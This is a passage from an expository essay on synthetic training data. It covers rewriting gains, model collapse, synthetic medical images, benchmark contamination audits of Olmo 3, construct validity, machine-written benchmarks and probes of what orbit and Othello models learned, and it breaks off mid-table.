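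The gains can be large when real text runs short. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models a tenth of the text usually recommended for their size. Developers normally repeat the text they have when it runs short. Measured by the amount of fresh text that would give the same improvement, adding rewrites helped 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition. At two of three model sizes, adding rewrites also beat training on an equivalent amount of fresh web text.

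Yu and Xiong trained their generator to stay faithful to each source document, so that it would add no outside knowledge. Gains from its rewrites therefore suggest that models normally fail to learn much of what is in their training text. But the generator had been trained on far more text, and they also rewarded it for producing text resembling FLAN, a separate collection of tasks. The rewrites may therefore have included some information about what test questions look like.

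In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of generated mathematics questions and answers. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose along a predictable curve, reaching 71.3 percent for the largest model. The team's often-quoted estimate that gains level off near 300 billion tokens is an extrapolation to more than 60 times the data they used. The curve is also based only on MATH scores, so it can't predict how well the models would do other mathematics.

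Synthetic data doesn't have to be language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before showing them any text. At 3 billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training. They traced the gains to practice at retrieving information from far back in a sequence. They found no consistent evidence that the sequences taught something like grammar, as earlier researchers had thought, so the accepted explanation is probably wrong.

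Commercial developers already use synthetic data at a larger scale than any of these experiments. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's training data, mostly by rewriting web pages with methods that build on BeyondWeb. This is good evidence that developers think the method works. Measuring the gain would require training a second model of the same size without the synthetic text, which would be very expensive.

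### How model collapse works

All these experiments used synthetic data for one generation. Model collapse develops over many generations, and a small example shows how it can happen even when the generator makes no mistakes.

Suppose a hospital has 100 scan reports and two of them mention a rare tumour. A generator learns that 2 percent of reports mention it, then writes 100 new reports, each with a 2 percent chance of doing so. On average, two of the new reports will mention the tumour, but there is about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) that none will.

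If none of the new reports mentions the tumour and the next generator trains only on those reports, neither it nor any later generator can write about the tumour. If four of the new reports mention it, the next generator learns a rate of 4 percent. Later generations can reverse that rise, but they can't bring the tumour back once it has disappeared. The average rate over many such hospitals stays at 2 percent, yet the chance that the tumour has vanished is about 28 percent after two generations, just over half after five and about 70 percent after ten. A finding in half of all reports would almost certainly survive.

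Real generators also leave out information for reasons other than chance. *AFCS* (2026) checked which facts survive when a model turns a source text into training data. Even one pass omitted many details, especially minor names, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates.

Counting the examples in each category won't always reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators over six rounds on small pictures of clothing and accessories. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The researchers had added noise to the synthetic images between rounds, which blurred the real bags and made other items look vaguely like bags. The warning about counts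 applies to large models too, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because the researchers trained on only 128 examples at a time.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with their *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the main reply, argues that the worst results depend on throwing away the old data, whereas in practice real and synthetic data accumulate together. When the researchers kept all the earlier data, the collapse no longer occurred.

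The reason is easiest to see for a model that learns a single number, such as the average height in a population. Suppose its first estimate, from a sample of real people, has an error with variance v. Each later generation draws an equally large sample of heights around the previous estimate, with the same spread as the population.

If each generation uses only the newest sample, it adds a fresh error of the same size. After n rounds of estimation the variance is n × v, which grows without limit. If each generation keeps all the earlier data, the nth sample is only one nth of the total and moves the average by only one nth of its own error. The variance is then

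v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow.

Later theory extends this result to more complex models. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, the error grows without limit if new data replaces the old, but almost surely stays bounded if all the data is kept. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that models that treat real and generated data alike can still avoid collapse as the real share shrinks towards zero.

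This is reassuring about average error but less so about rare cases. If the hospital keeps every report, the two original mentions of the tumour remain, but after ten generations they could be the only two among 1,100 reports, less than a tenth of the original rate. Adding new real reports would fix this, because each batch could include more mentions of the tumour.

Kang and colleagues describe their evidence on collapse as mixed. Dohmatob and colleagues had earlier suggested, based on simplified theory and a small model trained on children's stories, that even 1 percent synthetic data could cause lasting damage. In the much larger Meta experiment, rewritten pages caused no such damage, and the fitted curves predicted a lower final loss for mixtures than for web text alone. Textbook chapters did raise the loss in ways that resembled the predictions of collapse, particularly with little data.

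The textbook result is weak evidence of collapse, though, because textbook chapters cover a narrower range of writing than the web. A model trained on such a narrow range would do worse on varied tests even if people had written all of the text. The team trained only one generation, so their experiment is evidence against the claim that any synthetic data is harmful, but it can't show what happens by the fifth generation.

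### Gains in medical imaging

Medical imaging has the largest set of comparisons outside language. Folguera-Profitós, Piera-Jiménez and eight co-authors reviewed 160 studies that trained diagnostic models on generated scans and photographs. The table gives the median change when researchers added synthetic images to real ones. Precision and recall here measure the diagnoses, not the realism of the images.

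| Measure | What it describes | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of positive diagnoses that are right | +7.8% |
| Recall | Share of ill patients the model detects | +5.3% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients the model clears | +1.5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model gets right | +4.3% |
| AUC | How often an ill patient gets a higher score than a healthy one | +4.0% |
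| Dice | How well the model's outline matches an expert's | +1.2% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 4.3 percent would take an accuracy of 80 percent to about 83.4.

The Dice coefficient measures accuracy in segmentation, in which a model outlines something such as a tumour. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the model and the expert each mark 100 pixels and 80 coincide, the coefficient is 160/200, or 0.8. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

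Synthetic images did much worse as a replacement for real ones. When models trained only on synthetic images, the median Dice coefficient fell by 10.2 percent, which would take a coefficient of 0.8 to about 0.72. The reviewers suggest that segmentation needs exact boundaries, which a generator can easily get slightly wrong.

The gains are encouragingly consistent across measures, but their size is uncertain. More than 80 percent of the studies left out or only partly reported the sample size or spread of their results, so the reviewers couldn't give larger studies more weight. A study could also contribute several results to a median. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies, or 38 percent, to have a low overall risk of bias. This risk was difficult to judge, since each study's two raters initially agreed only 55 percent of the time.

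One of the reviewers' concerns was that some studies did not clearly separate the images used to build the generator from those used for testing, so the tests may not have been held out. If a generator has trained on the test patients, its synthetic images can carry information about them into the diagnostic model's training and inflate its test score.

Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez call for rigorous external validation, but they don't report in their main text how many of the 160 studies tested on outside data. The nearest available figure is for medical machine learning more broadly. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which only 24 percent of published studies tested on patients from elsewhere or compared such results with those of clinicians. If studies of synthetic images are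 similar, most of the gains in the table apply to the hospital that supplied the data, and to other hospitals only as far as they resemble it.

Synthetic data does not always help. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), researchers added generated images to a small set of trauma images, and adding more did not reliably improve the classifiers. The classifiers recognised the synthetic examples more often than matching real ones. The generator was apparently producing easy cases, which could teach the classifiers little new.

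### Tests at new clinical sites

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested their classifiers on patients from places that had supplied no labelled training images. They built image generators for chest X-rays, photographs of skin conditions and microscope slides of lymph nodes. They could specify the diagnosis, and sometimes also the hospital or the patient's sex, which let them add examples of groups that the real data underrepresented.

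The skin experiment produced the largest gain. Its labelled photographs came from Hawaii and California, and one of its test sets came from Australia. In one version, the researchers limited the training set to at most 100 images from the less common sex. Adding synthetic images then raised the detection of high-risk conditions, such as melanoma, by 27.3 percent in patients from the original population and by 63.5 percent in the Australian patients. The gap in detection between the sexes also shrank considerably among the Australian patients.

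The generator could supply outside information because it had trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, the other test location. It used these and the labelled American images to give the classifier labelled examples closer to the new patients. The result is good evidence for a developer who can collect unlabelled images from a new clinic before using the model there, but weaker evidence about a clinic whose images were not in the generator's training data.

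The X-ray experiment comes closer to that situation. The team trained the generator and classifier on one American collection and tested the classifier on 17,723 images from another, which a different institution had collected and labelled. The generator had not been trained on any of those images. The average AUC over five conditions still rose by a relative 5.2 percent, more than it did on the original collection, and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6 percent.

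This result is better than one might expect from a generator with no information about the new site, although the team did train it on a few extra X-rays with uncertain diagnoses, which they withheld from the classifier. After analyzing the skin images more closely, Ktena and colleagues suggest that varied, realistic synthetic examples bring the data from different sites closer together. They also think the examples help the classifier learn more complex boundaries between diagnoses and rely less on accidental features of the original images. Those features are unreliable at a new hospital, so relying on them less can help there even if nobody knows what the new images will look like.

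The slide experiment shows why the baseline matters as much as the test site. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and a classifier can mistake the colour for a sign of disease. At a hospital that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on, synthetic slides combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5 percent over a model with neither, but by only 3.2 percent over a model with the colour changes alone. The colour changes, which need much less computation than generating slides, therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

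A weak baseline creates a similar difficulty in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, which tested models on four outside groups of patients and found that synthetic scans improved generalisation. The original model, trained on only 181 scans from one centre, had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.626 on the outside groups, where 0.5 is guessing. External validation can show that synthetic data helped such a weak model, but not that it would help a hospital that already has a good one.

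## Audits of the benchmarks: whether test data is held out and measures what it claims

Developers measured many of the language-model gains described so far on public benchmarks. The questions in these benchmarks, and often the answers, are on the open web, where language models also get most of their training text. So a developer can't assume that a public test is held out. Someone has to check whether the training data contains its questions, verbatim or reworded. Even if it doesn't, a high score is only meaningful if the test measures the ability it is named after.

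### Exact and soft contamination

Training data can contain a test item word for word, which is called exact contamination, or contain the item's content in different words, which is called soft contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from the published training data of the language model Olmo 3.

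The test problem comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. It requires a function that takes a string of 0s and 1s and finds the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch. The training problem requires a function that takes a list of integers and finds the largest sum of any unbroken stretch.

Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test problem into the training problem. The string 0010001 becomes +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1. A program adds these up from left to right, remembers the highest total so far, and starts again from zero whenever the total falls below zero. The totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, so the answer is 4, from the stretch 001000, which has five 0s and one 1. A model that learned this method from the training problem only has to spot the substitution to solve the test problem.

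The longest run of words that the two problem statements share is "write a function", so a filter that looks for shared strings of ten words would let the training problem through. (The training problem also gets its own example wrong. It gives the sum of 2, 4, −3 and 5 as 11, when it is 8. The code that follows is fine.)

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This definition is broad, and one could object that a student who recognises a method from class in an exam has done nothing wrong. I think this objection holds for only some uses of a test.

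The pair undermines a score meant to show that a model can solve problems unlike any it has seen, but not one meant to show that the model knows the standard programming methods.

### How synthetic data can carry test questions

A generator has usually trained on a large part of the web, including pages that contain benchmark questions, worked solutions and discussions of both. When a developer asks it for a thousand school maths problems, some may be close variants of test questions. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) says a generator can pick up this knowledge from scraped web pages or from benchmark material that developers deliberately include in later training. The developer who uses the generator's output may never have touched the benchmark. Checking the source pages won't reveal the test content, because it comes from the generator's parameters.

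Rewriting web pages for training data can also introduce paraphrased test questions, because some pages quote the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues note that Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little rewritten text, so they expect semantic duplicates of test questions to be more common in the unpublished training data of other models.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

The team searched a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They embedded every text and ranked the training items by how close they were to each test problem. From the closest 0.1 percent in each of five datasets, they took 100 items per problem and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the flagged pairs.

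The judges were necessary because pairs with close embeddings aren't always duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 (out of a maximum of 1) were duplicates, but above 0.8 only 60 to 85 percent were.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming. Of the CodeForces duplicates, 63 percent used the same algorithm under a different problem statement and 15 percent were nearly word-for-word restatements. Some of the MBPP duplicates were in other programming languages, such as a Java program that reverses the vowels in a word.

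The search also found that at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction, appeared verbatim in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error. They deserve some credit for publishing their data, since nobody could have found the error otherwise.

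Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds. They checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed up to 30 percent of one type of duplicate and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. But even a low false-positive rate can inflate the prevalence figures, because a problem counts if it has a single match. If the judges wrongly flagged 1 percent of pairs, and these errors were independent, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicates would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^100).

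This hardly affects the MBPP result, because about 90 percent of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces the figure was 28 percent, rising to 76 percent only when the team checked 100 matches. The second judge should have removed many false alarms, but the CodeForces result is less certain.

### What published filters remove

The team then ran published contamination filters on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the percentage that each one removed.

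| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 (shared strings of 13 words) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All tested filters together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

These low numbers are unsurprising given how the filters work. The team surveyed the filters disclosed for nine models, and every named method compares strings of characters or words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions filtering by meaning, without describing the method. The filters might do better on raw data than in this test, because the Olmo developers had already removed some overlapping text before anyone searched for duplicates.

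Filtering by meaning seems feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two classifiers on their judges' labels, and in a held-out sample these found 84 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 89 percent of the MBPP ones. But because the labels came from the same judges, the classifiers probably repeat the judges' mistakes.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To measure their effect, the team split each of three benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 further training (fine-tuning) on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark for each of the three.

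If the model only memorises answers, its score should rise on the seen half alone. If its general ability improves, all three scores should rise. The team calls a rise on both halves but not on the control "shallow generalization".

The team made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. They used only the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. A program builds each mystery from a tree of clues, so they generated new stories from the same trees, or from trees with some branches changed. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the exercises and wrote alternative solutions. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped the subject matter, such as shapes for colours. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

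| Training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories with many branches changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded with new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half of the mysteries rose from 66 to almost 88 percent, although the model had not trained on any version of them. A developer who tested only on that half would have called it held out and reported a 22-point gain.

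The model improved on mysteries it hadn't seen, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. Because the same program wrote the training and test mysteries, the model probably learned how such stories are put together. It also learned from the worked answers that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for its training data. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote those answers instead, the fine-tuned model scored four to five points lower.

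Text on similar topics wasn't enough to produce the gain. When the team fine-tuned on the non-duplicate training items closest to MuSR, accuracy barely changed. But those items had a similarity of only about 0.4, so they weren't much like murder mysteries. The same comparison is more convincing on MBPP, where much closer items exist, and accuracy there also rose by only 2.4 points.

The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmarks is much weaker. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent when guessing would give about 24. A test that hard might not show a real improvement in detective reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's puzzles, including many in the "unseen"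 half.

The best-matched control, a second Python programming test called HumanEval, gave the opposite result. After training on MBPP duplicates, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. That looks more like an improvement in programming than shallow generalization. The team acknowledges all these limits and recommends that developers choose controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

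### Contamination at realistic rates

Most real training data is unrelated to the test problems, so the team also tried a more diluted mixture. They estimated the natural rate of duplicates from MBPP, where 40 percent of the items sampled from the 0.1 percent of training data closest to a test problem were duplicates. This gives four duplicates per 10,000 training items for each test problem (0.4 × 0.001).

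They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They trained one version of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples. For another version, they replaced 500 of those examples with four duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 beat the clean ones on the unseen mysteries by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points.

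The two Qwen results are fairly solid, and the gap was already there after five passes. Olmo 3 had no gap at that stage, and one opened later partly because the clean version fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The contaminated Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so its gain was not limited to MuSR.

Calling this mixture "realistic" overstates the case, though. The rate of four in 10,000 is for a single problem, and the team duplicated 125 problems at once, so murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training data. At the same rate, about a tenth of the training items would duplicate one of the 257 MBPP problems in the search, unless many items duplicated several problems at once. A share that high is just about plausible for exercises like "return the even numbers in a list", but much less so for long detective stories.

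### Why a word-overlap audit found so little

Niklaus and colleagues searched their rewritten web pages for ten-word strings from their twelve benchmarks and found almost none. In samples of 5 billion tokens per dataset, they flagged an average of 735 documents per billion tokens in the rewritten pages, compared with 841 in the original pages. In the worst combination of prompt and generator, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057 percent.

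Word overlap doesn't seem to have driven the scores in the comparison either. REWIRE, an earlier synthetic dataset, had about 1,900 flagged documents per billion tokens but scored slightly below DCLM, an ordinary web collection with 365.

Both audits can be right, because a ten-word match finds copied wording, while the Olmo 3 search targeted shared content. The drop from 841 to 735 might therefore mean only that rewriting paraphrased some test questions.

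The percentages also have different denominators, training documents for the 0.057 percent and test problems for the 76 and 100 percent. A tiny share of a huge dataset can cover a whole test. If those 5,991 documents all duplicated MBPP problems, there would be 23 for every problem in the test set.

Finally, none of the twelve benchmarks tests programming. People can ask for the same short program in many ways, but a question in a reading test such as SQuAD v2 is about one particular passage, so it probably has fewer semantic duplicates. Olmo 3's data contains no duplicates of MuSR questions, which shows how much the rate varies between benchmarks. The three-quarters rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for duplicates of the Hugging Face test questions in the rewritten pages. The pages are public, so someone could check by running the embedding search and the judges on them.

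### What 445 benchmarks measure

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its test data is held out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They filtered 46,114 papers with keywords and an automatic screen, then had 29 experts assess those that remained.

The reviewers distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task it sets and the metric that scores it. In GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. A model can fail such a problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error, even if its reasoning was sound.

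A benchmark's task can also be narrower than the ability it is meant to measure. Students sit the AIME, an American maths exam, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Success on the exam wouldn't predict how a model handles large, awkward numbers. Synthetic problems that imitate the exam would also use easy numbers, and a gain on the exam wouldn't reveal that the training data lacked harder ones.

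The review found that 78 percent of the benchmarks define what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions concern contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent use complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4 percent) provide evidence that they measure what they are meant to.

Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This matters for synthetic data because many of the gains are small. On a test of 250 questions, a model that gets 66 percent right has a standard error of three points from the choice of questions alone. A four-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance, although comparing their answers question by question makes the estimate more precise. Repeating the training, as Niklaus and colleagues did, measures how much scores vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on the choice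 of questions, which stays the same.

The review describes what researchers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody wrote down the evidence. It also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 16 percent figure is so low that these limitations don't change the overall finding much.

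### An attempt to quantify construct validity

Kearns (2025), one of the reviewers, tries to measure construct validity in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using a method from psychology. If several tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and researchers can use a statistical model to infer the ability from the pattern of scores. But bigger language models do better at nearly everything, so the ability inferred from a naive analysis may just reflect model size.

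Kearns's model lets size influence abilities and lets abilities influence scores:

ability = w × log(n) + ε

score = L × ability + error

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly an ability grows with size, ε is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain, and L is how heavily a test depends on the ability. Kearns estimated five abilities at once from the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

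In a standard analysis that ignored size, one ability accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns interprets these, in order, as something like simple counting and parsing; reasoning and a feel for meaning; and keeping track of many steps.

Kearns attributes this clearer picture to separating size from ability, but Kearns had also converted the scores to a scale that accounts for their S-shaped rise with size. An analysis in the thesis that used the converted scores but ignored size gave almost the same split, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the clearer picture probably comes mostly from the conversion.

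Kearns also tested whether the abilities could predict scores on a task the analysis had left out. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main existing method, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). Since all 19 tasks come from one collection of rather contrived puzzles, even an excellent prediction wouldn't show that the abilities matter outside that collection.

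Still, the method is a natural extension of the control benchmark. Results from thousands of models show which test scores normally rise together. If training on a synthetic dataset raises one of these scores but not the others, the developer has good reason to suspect that the model has learned that particular test rather than the skill it is meant to measure.

### Benchmarks written by machines

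Language models increasingly write the tests as well as the training data. Bean and colleagues found model-generated items in 31.2 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed. The same issue arises when simulated users serve as a test. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines how a benchmark changes when a model writes it instead of people.

They recreated parts of two reading tests with GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in 2024. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. An edited version adds the guitar to the losses, which reverses the answer. A model that understands the negation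 should answer both versions correctly.

The instructions for the original human writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. They had the model produce eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. After several rounds of revision, one of the researchers judged 72.8 percent of the CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

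Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human and machine versions without knowing which was which. They rated the machine-written questions as valid slightly more often than the human-written ones (64.5 versus 58.1 percent for CondaQA, and 81.2 versus 78.1 percent for DROP). Gill and colleagues think the model followed the guidelines closely, while the human writers interpreted them more freely and added some flair.

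But the machine-written tests were easier. On DROP, all five language models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written version, including models made by companies other than the one whose model wrote it. GPT-4-Turbo itself scored 59.3 on the original and 81.8 on the machine-written version. The differences on CondaQA were smaller, from 0.4 to 14.3 points.

Part of the DROP gap may exist because the original writers had to come up with questions that an older reading model couldn't answer. Gill and colleagues dropped that requirement because such questions can become unnatural, so the comparison isn't purely between human and machine writers. The prompts may also have contributed to the gap, since they broke the writing into simple steps.

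An easier test would still be useful if it ranked models correctly. On DROP, all five models ranked in the same order on both versions. On CondaQA, Llama 3.3 came first on the human questions and third on the machine-written ones. When a model had to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama fell from first to last. The percentages imply only about 44 sets of four passages in each version of the benchmark, so the exact order is uncertain, but a developer choosing between two models could have picked the wrong one.

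GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and current models can probably write harder questions. Researchers would still need to measure the difficulty of those questions by testing models on them alongside human-written ones, because expert readers in this study mostly found nothing wrong with the easier questions.

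## Experiments on what a model learned behind its score

A benchmark counts right answers, but a model can often reach the same answers in more than one way, and the difference may appear only on tasks the benchmark didn't cover. Researchers can study this by training a model on data that follows a known law and testing whether it can apply the law elsewhere. They can also plant a trait in a model that generates data and look for it in a model trained on that data.

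### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned how gravity works. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

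The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position on solar systems outside the training data. The squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than it would be from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state of the system. If a model has organised what it learned around the state, it should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on the state. The team tests this with an "inductive bias probe", named after inductive bias, a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another.

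To run the probe, the researchers make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the masses, positions and velocities. They label 100 examples with it, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and record the copy's predictions for unlabelled orbits. They do this 100 times, each time with a new quantity and a fresh copy of the original model. They then check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions across the 100 copies, and compare the result with that of a simple learner that receives the true state. They don't mark single predictions right or wrong, because many quantities would fit any 100 examples.

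The orbit model did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team also fine-tuned it to predict the force between planet and star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then used a symbolic regression program to search for a formula that fits the model's predictions. On five random samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three don't contain the distance. One of these is cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which gives almost the same force for every planet at any distance, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass. The same program found Newton's law all five times when they ran it on the predictions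 of a simple learner that received the true masses and distances and averaged the two most similar examples.

Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no formula, so the five odd results may only mean that the force predictions were bad. Vafa and colleagues therefore go a little further than the evidence when they conclude that the model behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample.

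A more serious worry is that the model may have lacked the information it needed. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so an orbit gives very little information about that mass. The team partly dealt with this by giving the model two force values from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from their motion. That model did no better, and its formula was m₁ / eʳ.

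So the failure was in what the model learned, not in the realism of its data. The simulated orbits followed Newton's law, except that the simulation left out the planets' slight pull on one another. Neither a realism score nor the model's near-perfect accuracy on held-out orbits would have predicted the problem.

The model in this experiment may still have learned something real about planets. Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained why they have that shape. A model that had learned to fit ellipses would likewise have learned a real feature of planetary motion, but not the force behind it.

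The team also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They supplied 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force at ten of those positions, but didn't mention that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The trial was small and the models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

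### Othello boards and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, suggested a legal next move 99.9 percent of the time.

For the probe, the team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that tracked the board should give all those games the same label. It should also often give different labels to games that end in different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with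 no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on 20 million games had made the transformer no better on the first measure and worse on the second.

The likely reason is that many different boards allow the same next moves, and the network only had to predict moves. It scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. When the team fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, their boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

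The simplest test used a marker that steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Every network always suggested a legal step. The probe scores were high for two positions but fell as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, the worst of the five designs, while the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Random labels are an unnatural task, though, and the Othello training did help with more natural ones. When the team fine-tuned the transformer to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a network with no previous Othello training. The transformer had learned a good deal about the board, even if it didn't use the board as a whole when it learned a new task from 100 examples.

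### Models that did recover the force

Later work suggests that the orbit model failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues encoded its data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published model and found that it had learned only an imprecise map of space. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

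Liu and colleagues then trained new models on plain coordinates, with some noise added to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that receives only the last two positions has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well. A model that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

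The team looked for both kinds of quantity inside the trained networks.

| Positions available | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
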